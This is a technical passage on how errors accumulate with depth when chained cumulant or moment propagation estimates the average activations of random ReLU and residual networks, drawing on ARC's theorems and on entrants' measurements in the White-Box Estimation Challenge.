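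This analysis assumes that the errors are not aligned with the means. As shown earlier, ReLU layers preserve an error of scale, in which every mean and standard deviation is too high by the same percentage. Such an error becomes more serious with depth because the variance falls. A 1 per cent error of scale adds about 0.00005 to the score of a network with one hidden layer, but about 0.004 to the score of one with 32, which equals the error from sampling with about 260 runs.

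### Why the ratio of depth to width matters

A rough calculation shows how width affects the error of mean propagation. In a wide random network, most of the error the method adds at each layer comes from ignoring the covariances between neurons. Any two neurons in a layer are weighted sums of the same n activations, so they are slightly correlated even though their weights are independent.

In the first layer, the squared correlation between two neurons averages 1/n. Each later layer adds another 1/n to 2/n, and the ReLUs remove only part of the existing correlation. The average squared correlation therefore grows in proportion to l/n. The squared relative error in the variance that mean propagation assigns to a pre-activation grows at the same rate.

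But an error in a variance affects the average after the ReLU only when the neuron is active on some inputs and inactive on others. The share of such neurons falls roughly as 1/l, because the means grow relative to the spread. The two trends cancel, so each layer adds roughly the same variance-normalised error, of order 1/n. The ignored covariances enter through products of random weights, so these errors have random signs. Their sum, including the l/L damping, is of order L/n.

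The calculation treats each layer's correlations as small, so it fails when L is comparable to n. For mean propagation in shallower networks, it suggests that the error depends on depth and width only through their ratio.

### What ARC has proved

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about cumulant propagation in random networks with polynomial activation functions, where the depth is fixed and the width n grows. For a target mean squared error of order ε², sampling takes about 1/ε² runs, each with about n² multiplications per layer, so the total computation is of order n²/ε². The first theorem shows that the basic version of cumulant propagation can match this amount of computation for any ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

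The second theorem covers high precision, where ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller. In this range, a more efficient version of the method needs computation of order n/ε², which is n times less than sampling. At width 256 and ε² = 1/n², or about 0.000015, sampling takes 65,536 runs and about 4 billion multiplications per layer. The theorem's rate gives about 17 million multiplications per layer, although the constants it leaves out could change that figure considerably.

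Storing high-order cumulants in a compressed form reduces the computation. A full list of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, but in cumulant propagation they have a structure that about n² numbers can represent exactly, and every step of the calculation preserves it. This "factorised" version gives the same estimates as the basic one. For K = 3 and above, it needs about n times less computation in wide networks, but the amount grows with the square of the depth rather than linearly. It can therefore need more computation than the basic version in a narrow, deep network.

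For any given depth, the second theorem guarantees that cumulant propagation beats sampling at high precision once the network is wide enough, but it doesn't specify the required width. The constants in both theorems may depend on L in any way, so the theorems would still be true if the required width doubled with each extra layer.

### The conjectured dependence on depth

As mentioned earlier, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the variance-normalised error is at most

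c_K (L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K depends only on K. They acknowledge that the dependence on depth is hard to analyse precisely. For K = 1 it agrees with the rough calculation above.

If the error actually follows this bound, going from 4 to 32 layers at fixed width multiplies the error by 8ᴷ, which is 8 for mean propagation, 64 for covariance propagation and 512 for K = 3. To keep the error unchanged, the width would also have to grow 8-fold, from 256 to 2,048. Covariance propagation multiplies n × n matrices at every layer, so it would take 8³ times as much computation per layer and, with 8 times as many layers, about 4,000 times as much overall.

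The conjectured error growth is still much slower than the exponential growth of interval bounds or products of matrix norms. Doubling the depth multiplies the error of covariance propagation by 4, whether from 4 layers to 8 or from 16 to 32. This is consistent with a gain of at most 1 on errors in the means.

### When a higher order stops helping

According to the conjectured formula, raising K by one multiplies the error by L/n times the ratio of the new constant to the old one. This reduces the error only if L/n is small enough to outweigh any increase in the constant. If each constant were ten times the previous one, a higher order would help at width 256 only in networks with fewer than about 25 layers. At width 16, it would not help even in a two-layer network.

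A higher order also requires more computation, which could instead be used for more samples. The basic version takes on the order of Lnᴷ⁺¹ multiplications, and one run of the network takes about Ln². With the same computation, sampling can therefore make about nᴷ⁻¹ runs, which gives it a score of 1/nᴷ⁻¹. Dividing this by the chain's score of (L/n)ᴷ shows that the chain's advantage is about n/Lᴷ, ignoring constants. Each increase in K reduces that advantage by a factor of L, because n times as much computation reduces sampling's error by a factor of n but the chain's by only n/L.

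With the factorised version, K = 3 takes only about L times as much compute as covariance propagation. Each further order still multiplies the compute by about n. For K of 3 or more, the chain's advantage is about n²/Lᴷ⁺¹. The table gives the results at width 256, with the factorised version used for K = 3 and K = 4 and every unknown constant set to 1.

| K | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 32 layers |
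|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 256 | 16 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 64 | 2 | 0.002 |

A number above 1 means the chain is more accurate than sampling for the same computation. The real constants are surely not all 1, so the individual numbers are unreliable, but the pattern should hold if the conjecture does. The advantage shrinks with depth at every order, and faster at higher orders. As depth grows, the low orders stay competitive longest, although they cannot reach high precision.

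### The experiments

Wu and colleagues tested this on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They varied K from 1 to 4 and ran the basic and factorised versions, along with "augmented" variants that carry more of the cumulants of order K + 1 but require more computation. To compare depths, they took one large network and stopped it after different numbers of layers. They measured the squared error over all output neurons and five random draws of the weights.

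They estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs per network. The estimates have a variance-normalised error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible compared with the errors of most of the chains.

In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage fell to a factor of between 10 and 100. With eight, the factorised versions began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues expect them to overtake sampling again in wider networks, as their theorems imply. The advantage falls similarly in the rough table above, from a factor of about 2,000 with two layers to 2 with eight at K = 4.

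They also compared the chains with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do. Quasi-Monte Carlo reduced the error of ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than the best chains did in shallow networks.

The results were much worse for narrow networks, especially deep ones. For some combinations of width and depth, the variance-normalised error exceeded 10, so a single run of the network would have given a better estimate. As noted earlier, a higher K can make the estimates worse in narrow networks, which would be expected if L/n were too large for the higher-order corrections to shrink.

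The results were similar for two smooth activation functions, tanh and GELU (which resembles the ReLU). Wu and colleagues added random biases to the tanh networks because, without them, reversing the sign of the input would reverse the sign of the output, so every average would be exactly zero.

At width 256, the error grows roughly as Lᴷ, which supports the conjecture, but the tests cover only a small range of depths. The first hidden layer introduces no error, so a network with two hidden layers has one approximate layer and a network with 12 has 11. A depth of 32 layers is well beyond this range, so the next set of measurements is needed to check whether the trend holds there.

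The comparison of operation counts also favours the chains somewhat. A third-order cumulant doesn't depend on the order of its three neurons, so a full list contains most values six times. Wu and colleagues left the duplicate calculations out of their counts, although their code still performs them. They also report that their program spends most of its time on minor operations that add little to the total count, an overhead they expect better code to remove.

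### Random weights with a fixed input

There is a much larger literature on random networks that fixes the input and averages over the weights. It, too, finds that departures from Gaussian behaviour depend on the ratio of depth to width. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, give an exact formula for one ReLU neuron. They scale the pre-activations to have variance 1 and find that after l hidden layers the fourth cumulant is

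3[(1 + 5/n)ˡ − 1].

Given the activations in one layer, each pre-activation in the next is exactly Gaussian, because it is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers. Its variance depends on the average square of those activations, which varies with the random draw of the earlier weights. Each layer multiplies this variance by an average of n independent random factors, each with mean 1 and variance 5. After l layers, the product of these averages has variance (1 + 5/n)ˡ − 1. The formula follows because the fourth cumulant of a Gaussian with a random variance is three times the variance of that variance.

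When l is much smaller than n, the formula gives a fourth cumulant of about 15l/n, so each layer adds a similar amount of non-Gaussianity. At width 256, the fourth cumulant is 0.06 after one hidden layer, 0.24 after four and 2.6 after 32. For comparison, it is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a symmetric two-sided exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails.

Nica and Ortmann use the fourth cumulant to correct the Gaussian density, and call the result a para-Gaussian distribution. They measure the error of each approximation as the largest difference, over all events, between the approximate and true probabilities. They prove that, at fixed depth and under some technical conditions, this error is of order 1/n for the ordinary Gaussian and 1/n² for the para-Gaussian.

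Their recursion for several inputs passes the covariances and fourth cumulants from layer to layer, much as a chain of heuristic estimates does. They compared it with simulations of a ReLU network of width 64 at depths of up to 32. The recursion was accurate while l/n was small and underestimated the fourth cumulants once l/n was of order 1.

More elaborate expansions have the same limitation. Nica and Ortmann trace the approach to a recursion by Yaida, which Roberts, Yaida and Hanin developed in a 2022 book using the informal methods of physics. Hanin later proved that at fixed depth, a neuron's cumulants of order 2k shrink as 1/nᵏ⁻¹ as the width n grows. But when the depth is comparable to the width, terms of every order contribute similar amounts, and no fixed number of cumulants describes the neuron adequately. For a single input, a neuron's variance is then log-normal, meaning that its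 logarithm is Gaussian.

### Limit theorems with explicit rates

Other researchers have proved bounds on how far a random network of a given width can be from its Gaussian limit. *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (Apollonio, De Canditiis and colleagues, 2023) derives explicit bounds for deep networks with Gaussian weights, in terms of the layer widths and the activation function. A table in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) lists several such results for networks whose layers all widen together. With Gaussian weights, the bounds for outputs on a fixed set of inputs shrink as 1/√n or 1/n, depending on how distance is measured and on the technical conditions.

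Balasubramanian and Ross extend the theory to weights that need not be Gaussian, but their rate is much slower and gets worse with depth. Their bound shrinks with width n roughly as n^(−1/6) for one hidden layer, n^(−1/36) for two, and n^(−1/1,296) for four. Halving the bound for two hidden layers would require a network about 70 billion times as wide.

They attribute the slow rate to their method of proof, which goes through the network layer by layer and loses some precision each time. The real distance from a Gaussian may shrink faster. But the example shows that small losses at each layer can combine in a proof, as they can in a chain of heuristic estimates, and produce a result that is of little use for deep networks.

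### Why these results don't settle the question

These results are averages over the weights, so they do not give the error of chained estimates for a particular network of the same kind, whose weights are fixed.

One reason is that the two kinds of non-Gaussianity have different sources. In Nica and Ortmann's single-input formula, the fourth cumulant grows because some draws of the weights amplify signals more than others. A chain uses the actual weights, so it can calculate much of this amplification instead of treating it as random. Averaging over the weights also removes quantities the chain needs, such as an output's mean and third cumulant.

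The fixed-input results can still help predict the typical size of those quantities. For a fixed network, the square of the average output equals the average product of the outputs on two independent inputs. Averaging this product over the weights gives the mean square of the quantity the chain has to estimate. The correlation recursion earlier in this section uses the same idea. The same method with more inputs gives the typical sizes of higher cumulants, and therefore how much a chain leaves out when it ignores them.

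But a typical size doesn't show how the errors from successive layers combine, because that depends on the chain's approximations as well as on the network. Wu and colleagues list as an open problem whether any estimator that works from the weights alone can match sampling as the number of layers tends to infinity.

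## What measurements of a 32-layer chain show

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve on the methods of Wu and colleagues. In its announcement, ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows". The first full round used networks with 32 hidden layers, compared with the 12 that Wu and colleagues had tested. Several entrants measured where chained estimates go wrong at that depth.

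### The contest and its evidence

Entrants in AIcrowd's White-Box Estimation Challenge received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer, given standard Gaussian inputs. They could use any method, including sampling. The networks were 256 neurons wide, with He initialisation and no biases. A warm-up round used 8 hidden layers. *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (AIcrowd, 2026) raised the depth to 32, starting on 18 June, and allowed 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per network, enough for about 65,000 sample runs.

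According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep. The ratio of depth to width is 1/64, down from 1/8 in the first phase, so the first phase tests chained estimates more severely.

The evidence below comes from entrants' write-ups, none of which has been peer-reviewed. The two most detailed accounts of chained estimates are James Henry's *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (2026) and *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), by the entrant hyojun_kwon (Kwon, below). Both entrants relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write code and draft the text. Henry had a separate instance of Claude check his figures against his published scripts. Some of Kwon's 32-layer results come from only three networks, and Kwon withdrew an earlier finding, based on a single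 random seed, after a larger test contradicted it.

ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offered $10,000 for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. The prize gave entrants a reason to publish, but also to fit a single explanation to their measurements. The measurements are more reliable than the explanations, especially when several entrants made the same measurement. Henry (username jamesrahenry) collected many of the measurements in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the published write-ups.

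### One layer's error and the whole chain's

Henry measured the per-layer error at the last layer by giving its closure the true mean and covariance of its inputs, taken from at least 100 million runs of each network. The estimated averages had a mean squared error of 1.16 × 10⁻⁶. Covariance propagation through all 32 layers gave an error of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, 52 times as large. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.001 and 0.008, in activations with an average square of about 1.

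A Gaussian closure with correct inputs is therefore quite accurate even at layer 32. Henry concludes from this test that the main obstacle in deep networks is the way errors build up. He had expected it to be the missing higher cumulants.

At this width and depth, the chain is about as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Kwon puts the variance of a single run at about 0.035, which gives the chain a variance-normalised error of about 0.0017, the same as averaging about 600 runs. Covariance propagation needs two multiplications of 256 × 256 matrices per layer, about as much computation as 512 runs. The rough table in the previous section, which set every unknown constant to 1, showed the chain as four times worse than sampling.

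Henry (jamesrahenry) later compared the analytic and sampling methods directly, and reports on his blog a ratio of 1.04 between them at width 256 and depth 32. The depth at which sampling overtakes the analytic method rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024.

However, the chain uses less than 1 per cent of the contest's budget and can't use the rest to reduce its error. Sampling becomes more accurate as it uses more of the budget, and Henry's own sampling entry reached an error of 1.61 × 10⁻⁶, about 39 times lower than the chain's.

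### Which statistics carry the error

To find which part of the chain's description goes wrong, Henry reset some statistics to their true values at every layer and let the chain calculate the rest.

| Reset to the true value at each layer | Final mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Means | 1.64 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Variances | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Whole covariance matrix | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Means and covariance matrix | 1.16 × 10⁻⁶ |

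Correcting the means removes 97 per cent of the error, even though the covariances are still wrong. Correcting the covariances makes the estimate worse, and correcting only the variances triples the error.

Other entrants also found that most of the error comes from the means. The *Technique census* reports that an entrant called amalgonim got an error of 1.37 × 10⁻⁶ by combining true means with the chain's variances, and 7.07 × 10⁻⁵ by combining the chain's means with true variances. Kwon, whose chain also tracks each neuron's skew, corrected the means at the last layer only, which reduced the error from 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶.

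These results show that the error reaches the last layer through the means, but it could have started elsewhere. An error in a variance at one layer causes an error in the estimated means after the ReLU. Henry's covariance reset gives better evidence of the source. With the true covariance matrix at every layer, the only new errors are in the means, and they arise because the closure assumes a Gaussian shape. These errors alone build up to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than the ordinary chain's total. The chain's covariance errors must therefore offset some of the error in the means.

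The two-neuron network from earlier shows how this can happen. Its third-layer estimate was 0.841. The mean used to compute it was too high, which raised the estimate, and the variance was too low, which lowered it. Correcting only the variance raises the estimate to 0.848, further from the true value of 0.798.

Kwon's tests at depth 32 gave similar results. Combining true variances with approximate covariances increased the final error tenfold, which Kwon attributes to the inconsistency between the two. Using the true covariance matrix throughout reduced the error in the first half of the network but increased the final error by 5 per cent. When fitted corrections kept the means roughly right, the true covariance matrix reduced the final error by 32 per cent. Accurate covariances are therefore useful only in a chain whose means are already accurate.

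### Why a better step need not give a better chain

Before the contest moved to 32 layers, Kwon ran a series of substitution tests at depth 8. Each test replaced one or more estimated quantities with their true values to find how far better estimates could reduce the error. Using the true mean, variance and skew at the last layer reduced the error from about 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, so about 90 per cent of the error came from earlier layers. The true mean alone reduced the error by a factor of seven, while the true variance or skew alone barely changed it.

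Kwon then added the fourth cumulant to the closure. This made a single step about 50 times more accurate when its inputs were correct, but changed the final error by less than 1 per cent. The new term improves only the averages that the closure calculates from a given mean, variance and skew. It doesn't correct the errors already in those inputs, and the chain still roughly approximates the covariances and skews it passes on. At depth 32, adding the true fourth cumulant increased the final error by 31 per cent.

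Henry tried a more complete set of corrections, based on the true third and fourth cumulants. For a single layer with correct inputs, they reduced the error in the means from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and nearly eliminated the error in the average squares. Another term explained 95 per cent of the variation in the errors of the covariances. But when he used these corrections in the chain, the final error rose from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

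A sign error could produce such a result. The *Technique census* reports that several entrants who said cumulant corrections made their estimates worse had the wrong sign in the third-cumulant term. Henry's corrections probably did not have this error, since they worked so well on a single layer. The census also reports that corrections with the right sign still make estimates worse inside the chain.

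According to Henry, the chain's errors partly cancel, so removing some of them leaves the rest uncancelled. This fits the covariance reset, but it doesn't fully explain why the corrections fail. The chain starts with exact inputs, so if every corrected step is nearly exact, there should be little error to accumulate or cancel. A large final error means the small remaining errors must have grown, so the corrected chain probably has a higher gain than the ordinary one.

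Kwon describes one way this could happen. The size of a skew correction depends on the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation. If the chain combines a true third cumulant with a standard deviation that is slightly too small, the correction is too large, and the error passes to the next layer. In Kwon's depth-8 tests, using true means alone gave an error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, while adding true skews raised it to 9.4 × 10⁻⁶. A step that is very accurate for exact inputs can therefore still be inaccurate when its inputs are slightly wrong.

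### Third-order cumulants at depth 32

Kwon also ran ARC's own code for cumulant propagation at four depths, with three networks at each. At depth 4, the results matched the theory well. The error fell from 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for K = 1 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for K = 2 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for K = 3. At depth 32, the error was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for K = 2 and 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ for K = 3, and on one of the three networks K = 3 had a larger error than K = 2.

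The table below shows how the benefit of the third cumulants disappears. Kwon reports errors without dividing them by the variance of a single run, which falls with depth. The last column gives the errors after this division, using the infinite-width variances from the previous section.

| Hidden layers | Error of K = 2 divided by error of K = 3 | Growth of K = 3 error from the row above | Variance-normalised growth |
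|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | – | – |
| 8 | 55 | 3.1× | 6× |
| 16 | 8 | 7.9× | 18× |
| 32 | 1.3 | 11.8× | 32× |

Under the formula that Wu and colleagues conjecture, doubling the depth would multiply the K = 3 error by 8. In Kwon's data, the error grew more slowly than that at first and then much faster. From 4 to 32 layers it grew about 3,600-fold, compared with 512-fold under the formula. For K = 2, the formula gives 64-fold growth over the same range. Kwon's figures give about 100-fold, or about 50-fold if Kwon's 32-layer error is replaced with Henry's, which comes from 40 networks. The trend that Wu and colleagues found at up to 12 layers therefore seems to hold at 32 for covariance propagation (K = 2) but not for K = 3. Their conjecture is an upper bound with an unspecified constant, so these measurements don't refute it.

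Three networks are too few to establish that K = 3 stalls. An update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes tests on 30 networks by an entrant called Team Puffi. The results imply an error at layer 32 of roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for K = 3 and about half as much for K = 4. The K = 3 error is a seventh of Kwon's. If these results are right, third-order cumulants still reduce the error about fivefold at this depth, and one or more unusually bad networks may have inflated Kwon's average.

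Team Puffi also found that higher orders lose accuracy faster with depth. They fitted the error to a power of the depth and got exponents of 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4. If these exponents describe the error before division by the variance, the normalised error grows faster than the conjectured Lᴷ at both orders.

Kwon could not measure K = 4 at 32 layers because the calculation ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

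### Accumulation or cancellation

Henry and Kwon agree that drift in the means dominates the final error, but they describe the drift differently. Kwon argues that the gain on the means is close to 1, so each layer passes on the errors it inherits without damping them and adds its own. Henry argues that errors made at different layers tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. He says the chain suppresses random noise but amplifies small coherent errors. The *Technique census* accepts both accounts but acknowledges that no one has derived the cancellation mathematically.

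The chain's error is 52 times a single layer's error. By the earlier rule for equal errors at gain 1, the ratio would be 32 for random signs and 1,024 for coherent errors. (Strictly, the figures are 31 and 961, because the first layer makes no error.) On this first comparison, 52 looks close to the random case.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the layers do not all make equal errors and the gain is not exactly 1. Henry measured a one-step error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ at layer 8, over three times the error at layer 32. In the previous section's calculation, the mean-squared gain rises from 0.5 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last, so later layers remove most of the random error from early ones. With those gains, equal random errors would add up to only about 10 times the last layer's error. If we also interpolate between Henry's two measurements to allow for larger errors in earlier layers,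 the total rises to about 14 times. The measured total is 52 times, so part of the error is probably coherent.

A test by Kwon avoids some of these assumptions. Kwon restarted the chain from nearly exact statistics a few layers before the end and measured the squared error that had built up by the last layer. It was 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ after four layers and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ after eight, 2.8 times as much. By the same rule, it would have doubled with random signs and quadrupled with coherent errors, so the result is between the two. It would have less than doubled if errors from successive layers mostly cancelled, as Henry suggests.

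Much of the coherent part is an overestimate that all the neurons share. Henry and the census both report that an entrant called pscamillo found the Gaussian closure's final estimates to be too high by a nearly constant percentage. Multiplying them all by 0.992 reduced the squared error about threefold, so a shared overestimate of 0.8 per cent accounts for about two-thirds of the original squared error. Spread evenly over 31 layers, this overestimate would be only about 0.026 per cent per layer.

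This is the error of scale described earlier, which ReLU layers pass on without damping. Removing two-thirds of Henry's 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ leaves 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 17 times the one-step error and close to the 14 times expected from random errors. The match is rough because the figures come from different networks and slightly different chains, but it suggests that the total error combines a small coherent overestimate with many random errors that mostly fade.

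Kwon's other measurements also suggest that some early errors persist. Keeping the means correct through the first eight layers removed 56 per cent of the avoidable error at the end, and doing so through the first twelve removed 71 per cent. If all the errors were random and damped as calculated above, the first eight layers would account for less than 10 per cent of the total. If all were equal, coherent and undamped, correcting those layers would remove about 40 per cent, and correcting twelve about 60 per cent. The measured figures are closer to the coherent case.

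### The cost of trading variance for bias

Henry's claim that the chain amplifies coherent errors rests mainly on an experiment with his contest entry, a chain with fitted corrections that used cumulants measured from 4,096 sample runs. Those measurements were noisy, so he applied a filter that shrank the less reliable values towards zero. Such filters add a small bias but normally remove enough noise to reduce the overall error.

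In this case the error nearly doubled. The filter reduced the variance of the final estimates by 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ but increased their squared bias by 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, about 16 times the reduction in variance. Henry concludes that a chain tolerates noise much better than bias.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the figure of 16 comes from one filter tested on the same ten networks he had used to fit the corrections. He had fitted the corrections to unfiltered measurements, so some of the extra error came from applying them to filtered ones. When he refitted them to filtered measurements and tested them on other networks, the filter raised the error by 22 per cent, instead of nearly doubling it.

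The experiment doesn't show that errors cancel between layers either. Coherent errors build up much faster than random ones even at gain 1, so a shift towards bias would increase the final error under Kwon's account as well as Henry's.

The covariance reset is still the strongest evidence for cancellation, because it shows that errors in the covariances offset part of the error in the means. This is compatible with Kwon's restart test, in which errors from successive layers reinforced each other overall. Kwon's description of undamped accumulation fits the shared overestimate, but the calculated gains suggest that it overstates how much errors with random signs build up.

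The fan construction described earlier could test both accounts directly, because it separates each layer's contribution to the final error. If those contributions tended to have opposite signs, that would support Henry's account. Neither write-up reports this measurement.

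## Whether residual connections damp or amplify errors

The networks in the estimation challenge had no shortcuts around their layers. Many modern deep networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A residual block takes a vector x and returns

x + f(x),

where f, the branch, is usually a small network with one or two weight matrices. The running total that passes from block to block is known as the residual stream.

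The average output of the block is E[x] + E[f(x)]. Suppose the chain's estimate of E[x] has a small error e. The identity path, which copies x, passes e on unchanged. The branch starts from the same wrong input, so its estimated average is off by roughly Be, where B is the branch's gain matrix, and its closure adds a new error d. The error after the block is then

e + Be + d.

A plain random ReLU layer shrinks errors in the means, but the identity path of a residual block passes them on unchanged. The block can shrink an inherited error only if its branch responds in the opposite direction. If each branch cancels 1/32 of the error that reaches it, 36 per cent of the original error remains after 32 blocks.

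If a residual branch responds to an incoming error with an error in the same direction and a times as large, the error grows by a factor of (1 + a)^L over L blocks. Over 32 blocks, this factor is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, for a = 1, and about 2.7 for a = 1/32. If every block also adds a new error of equal size, the total at a = 1/32 is about 54 times one of them. Most of that total comes from adding the 32 errors, which would give 32 times a single error without any amplification.

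### Scaling each branch by 1/L

One way to get a gain of 1/32 is to multiply each branch's output by 1/32. This also divides the branch's closure error by 32, so the total error falls from 54 times to about 1.7 times the error of one unscaled branch.

With this scaling, each block computes x + F(x)/L, which is one Euler step of length 1/L for the differential equation dx/dt = F(x). The L blocks together cover one unit of time. As in the solver theory described earlier, adding blocks shortens each step but barely changes the total amplification.

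The new errors behave differently from a solver's, whose total shrinks towards zero as its steps get shorter. Halving the scale of a branch only halves its closure error, because the branch's input is just as far from Gaussian as before. Halving the scale and doubling the number of blocks therefore leaves the total error unchanged. A very deep network of this kind is no harder for a chain than a moderately deep one, but it isn't much easier.

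### Scaling each branch by 1/√L

In a random network, scaling each branch by 1/L shrinks it too much to be useful. Branches with independent random weights point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add. The L scaled branches together contribute a variance of only about 1/L, so the network barely changes its input. Scaling by 1/√L instead gives a total contribution of about 1 at any depth, which keeps the variance of the stream bounded while the branches still have a real effect on it.

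Whether the errors also stay bounded depends on their directions. The table gives the total error after 32 blocks, assuming an unscaled branch responds to an inherited error with an error of equal size. Totals are multiples of the closure error of one unscaled branch. In the "aligned" column, all the responses and new errors point the same way. In the "random" column, their directions are unrelated, so the squares of their sizes add.

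| Each branch multiplied by | Aligned | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 billion | 66,000 |
| 1/√32 | 180 | 1.3 |
| 1/32 | 1.7 | 0.18 |

With 64 blocks and a scale of 1/√64, the total error is still 1.3 if the blocks' errors are random, but it rises to about 1,900 if they are aligned. Scaling by 1/√L therefore controls random errors but not aligned ones.

### The correlation between the stream and the branch

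Residual blocks also create an error that plain layers don't have. The variance of a sum is

Var(x + f(x)) = Var(x) + Var(f(x)) + 2Cov(x, f(x)),

and the last term is rarely zero, because the branch computes f(x) from x itself. If x is a standard Gaussian number and f is a ReLU, the three terms are 1, 0.341 and 1, for a total of 2.341. A chain that treats the stream and the branch as independent gets 1.341, which is 43 per cent too low.

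Kuang and Lin (2026) include this term in their closure. For a branch neuron that applies a ReLU to a Gaussian pre-activation Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its covariance with any stream neuron X is

Cov(ReLU(Y), X) = Φ(μ/σ) Cov(Y, X).

This follows from Stein's lemma, which says that for jointly Gaussian Y and X, the covariance of g(Y) with X is Cov(Y, X) times the average slope of g. The average slope of a ReLU is the probability that the neuron is active. The Hermite expansion of the previous kind of covariance has infinitely many terms, but here only the first term remains because X is linear.

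Many branches have a second weight matrix V after the ReLU, so that the block computes x + V ReLU(Wx + b). If Σ is the covariance of the stream, K the covariance of the ReLU outputs, and D a diagonal matrix of the neurons' probabilities of being active, the new covariance is

Σ + VKVᵀ + VDWΣ + (VDWΣ)ᵀ.

An independence assumption drops the last two terms. For a branch with several nonlinear layers, Kuang and Lin join the residual stream and the branch's activations into one longer vector, so they can track the covariance between the two until the block adds them.

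Omitting the covariance between the branch and the stream becomes relatively worse when the branch is scaled down, because multiplying the branch by 1/32 divides its variance by 1,024 but the covariance by only 32. For example, if a single number x is initially standard Gaussian and x + ReLU(x)/32 is applied thirty-two times, positive inputs grow by a factor of 2.68 and negative ones do not change, so the exact answer is easy to calculate.

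| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Gaussian closure with the stream–branch covariance | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Gaussian closure without it | 0.53 | 1.0 |

Without the covariance, the chained estimate shows almost no change in the variance, and its mean is 21 per cent too low. A ReLU branch with a positive weight always rises with its input, so the omitted covariance has the same sign in every block.

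Random weights give the cross terms between the stream and the branch random signs. These terms cancel when averaged over the neurons of a very wide layer, so theories of infinitely wide networks can leave them out. At width 256, they still matter to a chain of estimates that tracks individual covariances. Suppose the stream's neurons are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights in W and V have variances 2/n and 1/n. With an unscaled branch, the cross terms alone then give two different neurons a covariance of magnitude about 1/16, which is as large as the covariances in a plain random layer.

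### Finite width

The same cross term determines how much a finite residual network differs from the infinite-width theory. For one fixed input, adding a branch changes the squared length of the stream from |x|² to |x|² + 2x·f(x) + |f(x)|². With the weights above and a scale of 1/√L, the middle term changes the squared length by a random fraction with variance 4/(nL). Over L blocks, these variances add up to about 4/n whatever the depth, or 0.016 at width n = 256.

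In a plain ReLU network, the corresponding variance after 32 layers is 0.86, by the formula of Nica and Ortmann given earlier. Labatie proves that, in plain networks with He initialisation, the logarithm of the signal's mean square drifts downwards in proportion to depth and its spread grows as the square root of depth. Both effects vanish at infinite width. In residual networks with 1/√L scaling, the departure from the infinite-width limit depends on 1/n instead of L/n.

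This comparison is again an average over weights for a fixed input, so it doesn't give a chain's error directly. But the same reasoning suggests that the variance-normalised error of mean propagation would stay at order 1/n as such a network gets deeper, instead of growing as L/n. The correlations between neurons build up more slowly, and each branch adds only 1/L of the squared error that an unscaled one would. Wu and colleagues used plain networks in their experiments, so they didn't test this prediction.

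### How signals and gradients grow

Many residual networks do not scale their branches. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analyze this case for random, fully connected networks of infinite width. They track the mean square of the stream, the similarity of two inputs, and the mean square of the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in an earlier layer.

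Tanh's output always lies between −1 and 1, so each branch can add only a limited amount to the stream, and the stream's mean square grows in proportion to depth. Larger inputs push tanh into its flat regions, so later branches respond less and less to an error. The squared gradient therefore grows roughly as e^(A√l) over l layers, where A depends on the weights, instead of exponentially in l as in a chaotic plain network.

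Growth that is slower than exponential can still be large. In the simpler of the paper's two architectures, with pre-activation weights of variance 1/n, A is about 1.06. Over 1,000 layers, the leading term alone multiplies the squared gradient by about 10¹⁴.

ReLU branches have no upper limit, and with them the growth stays exponential. If the weights before and after the ReLU have variances σw²/n and σv²/n, each block multiplies the squared gradient by

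1 + σv²σw²/2.

In one simulation this factor was 2.27, and the values became too large for the computer to represent after about 100 layers. A skip connection therefore doesn't guarantee slow growth. If the ReLU is raised to a power below 1, the stream grows only polynomially, and for powers between ¾ and 1 the gradient provably does too.

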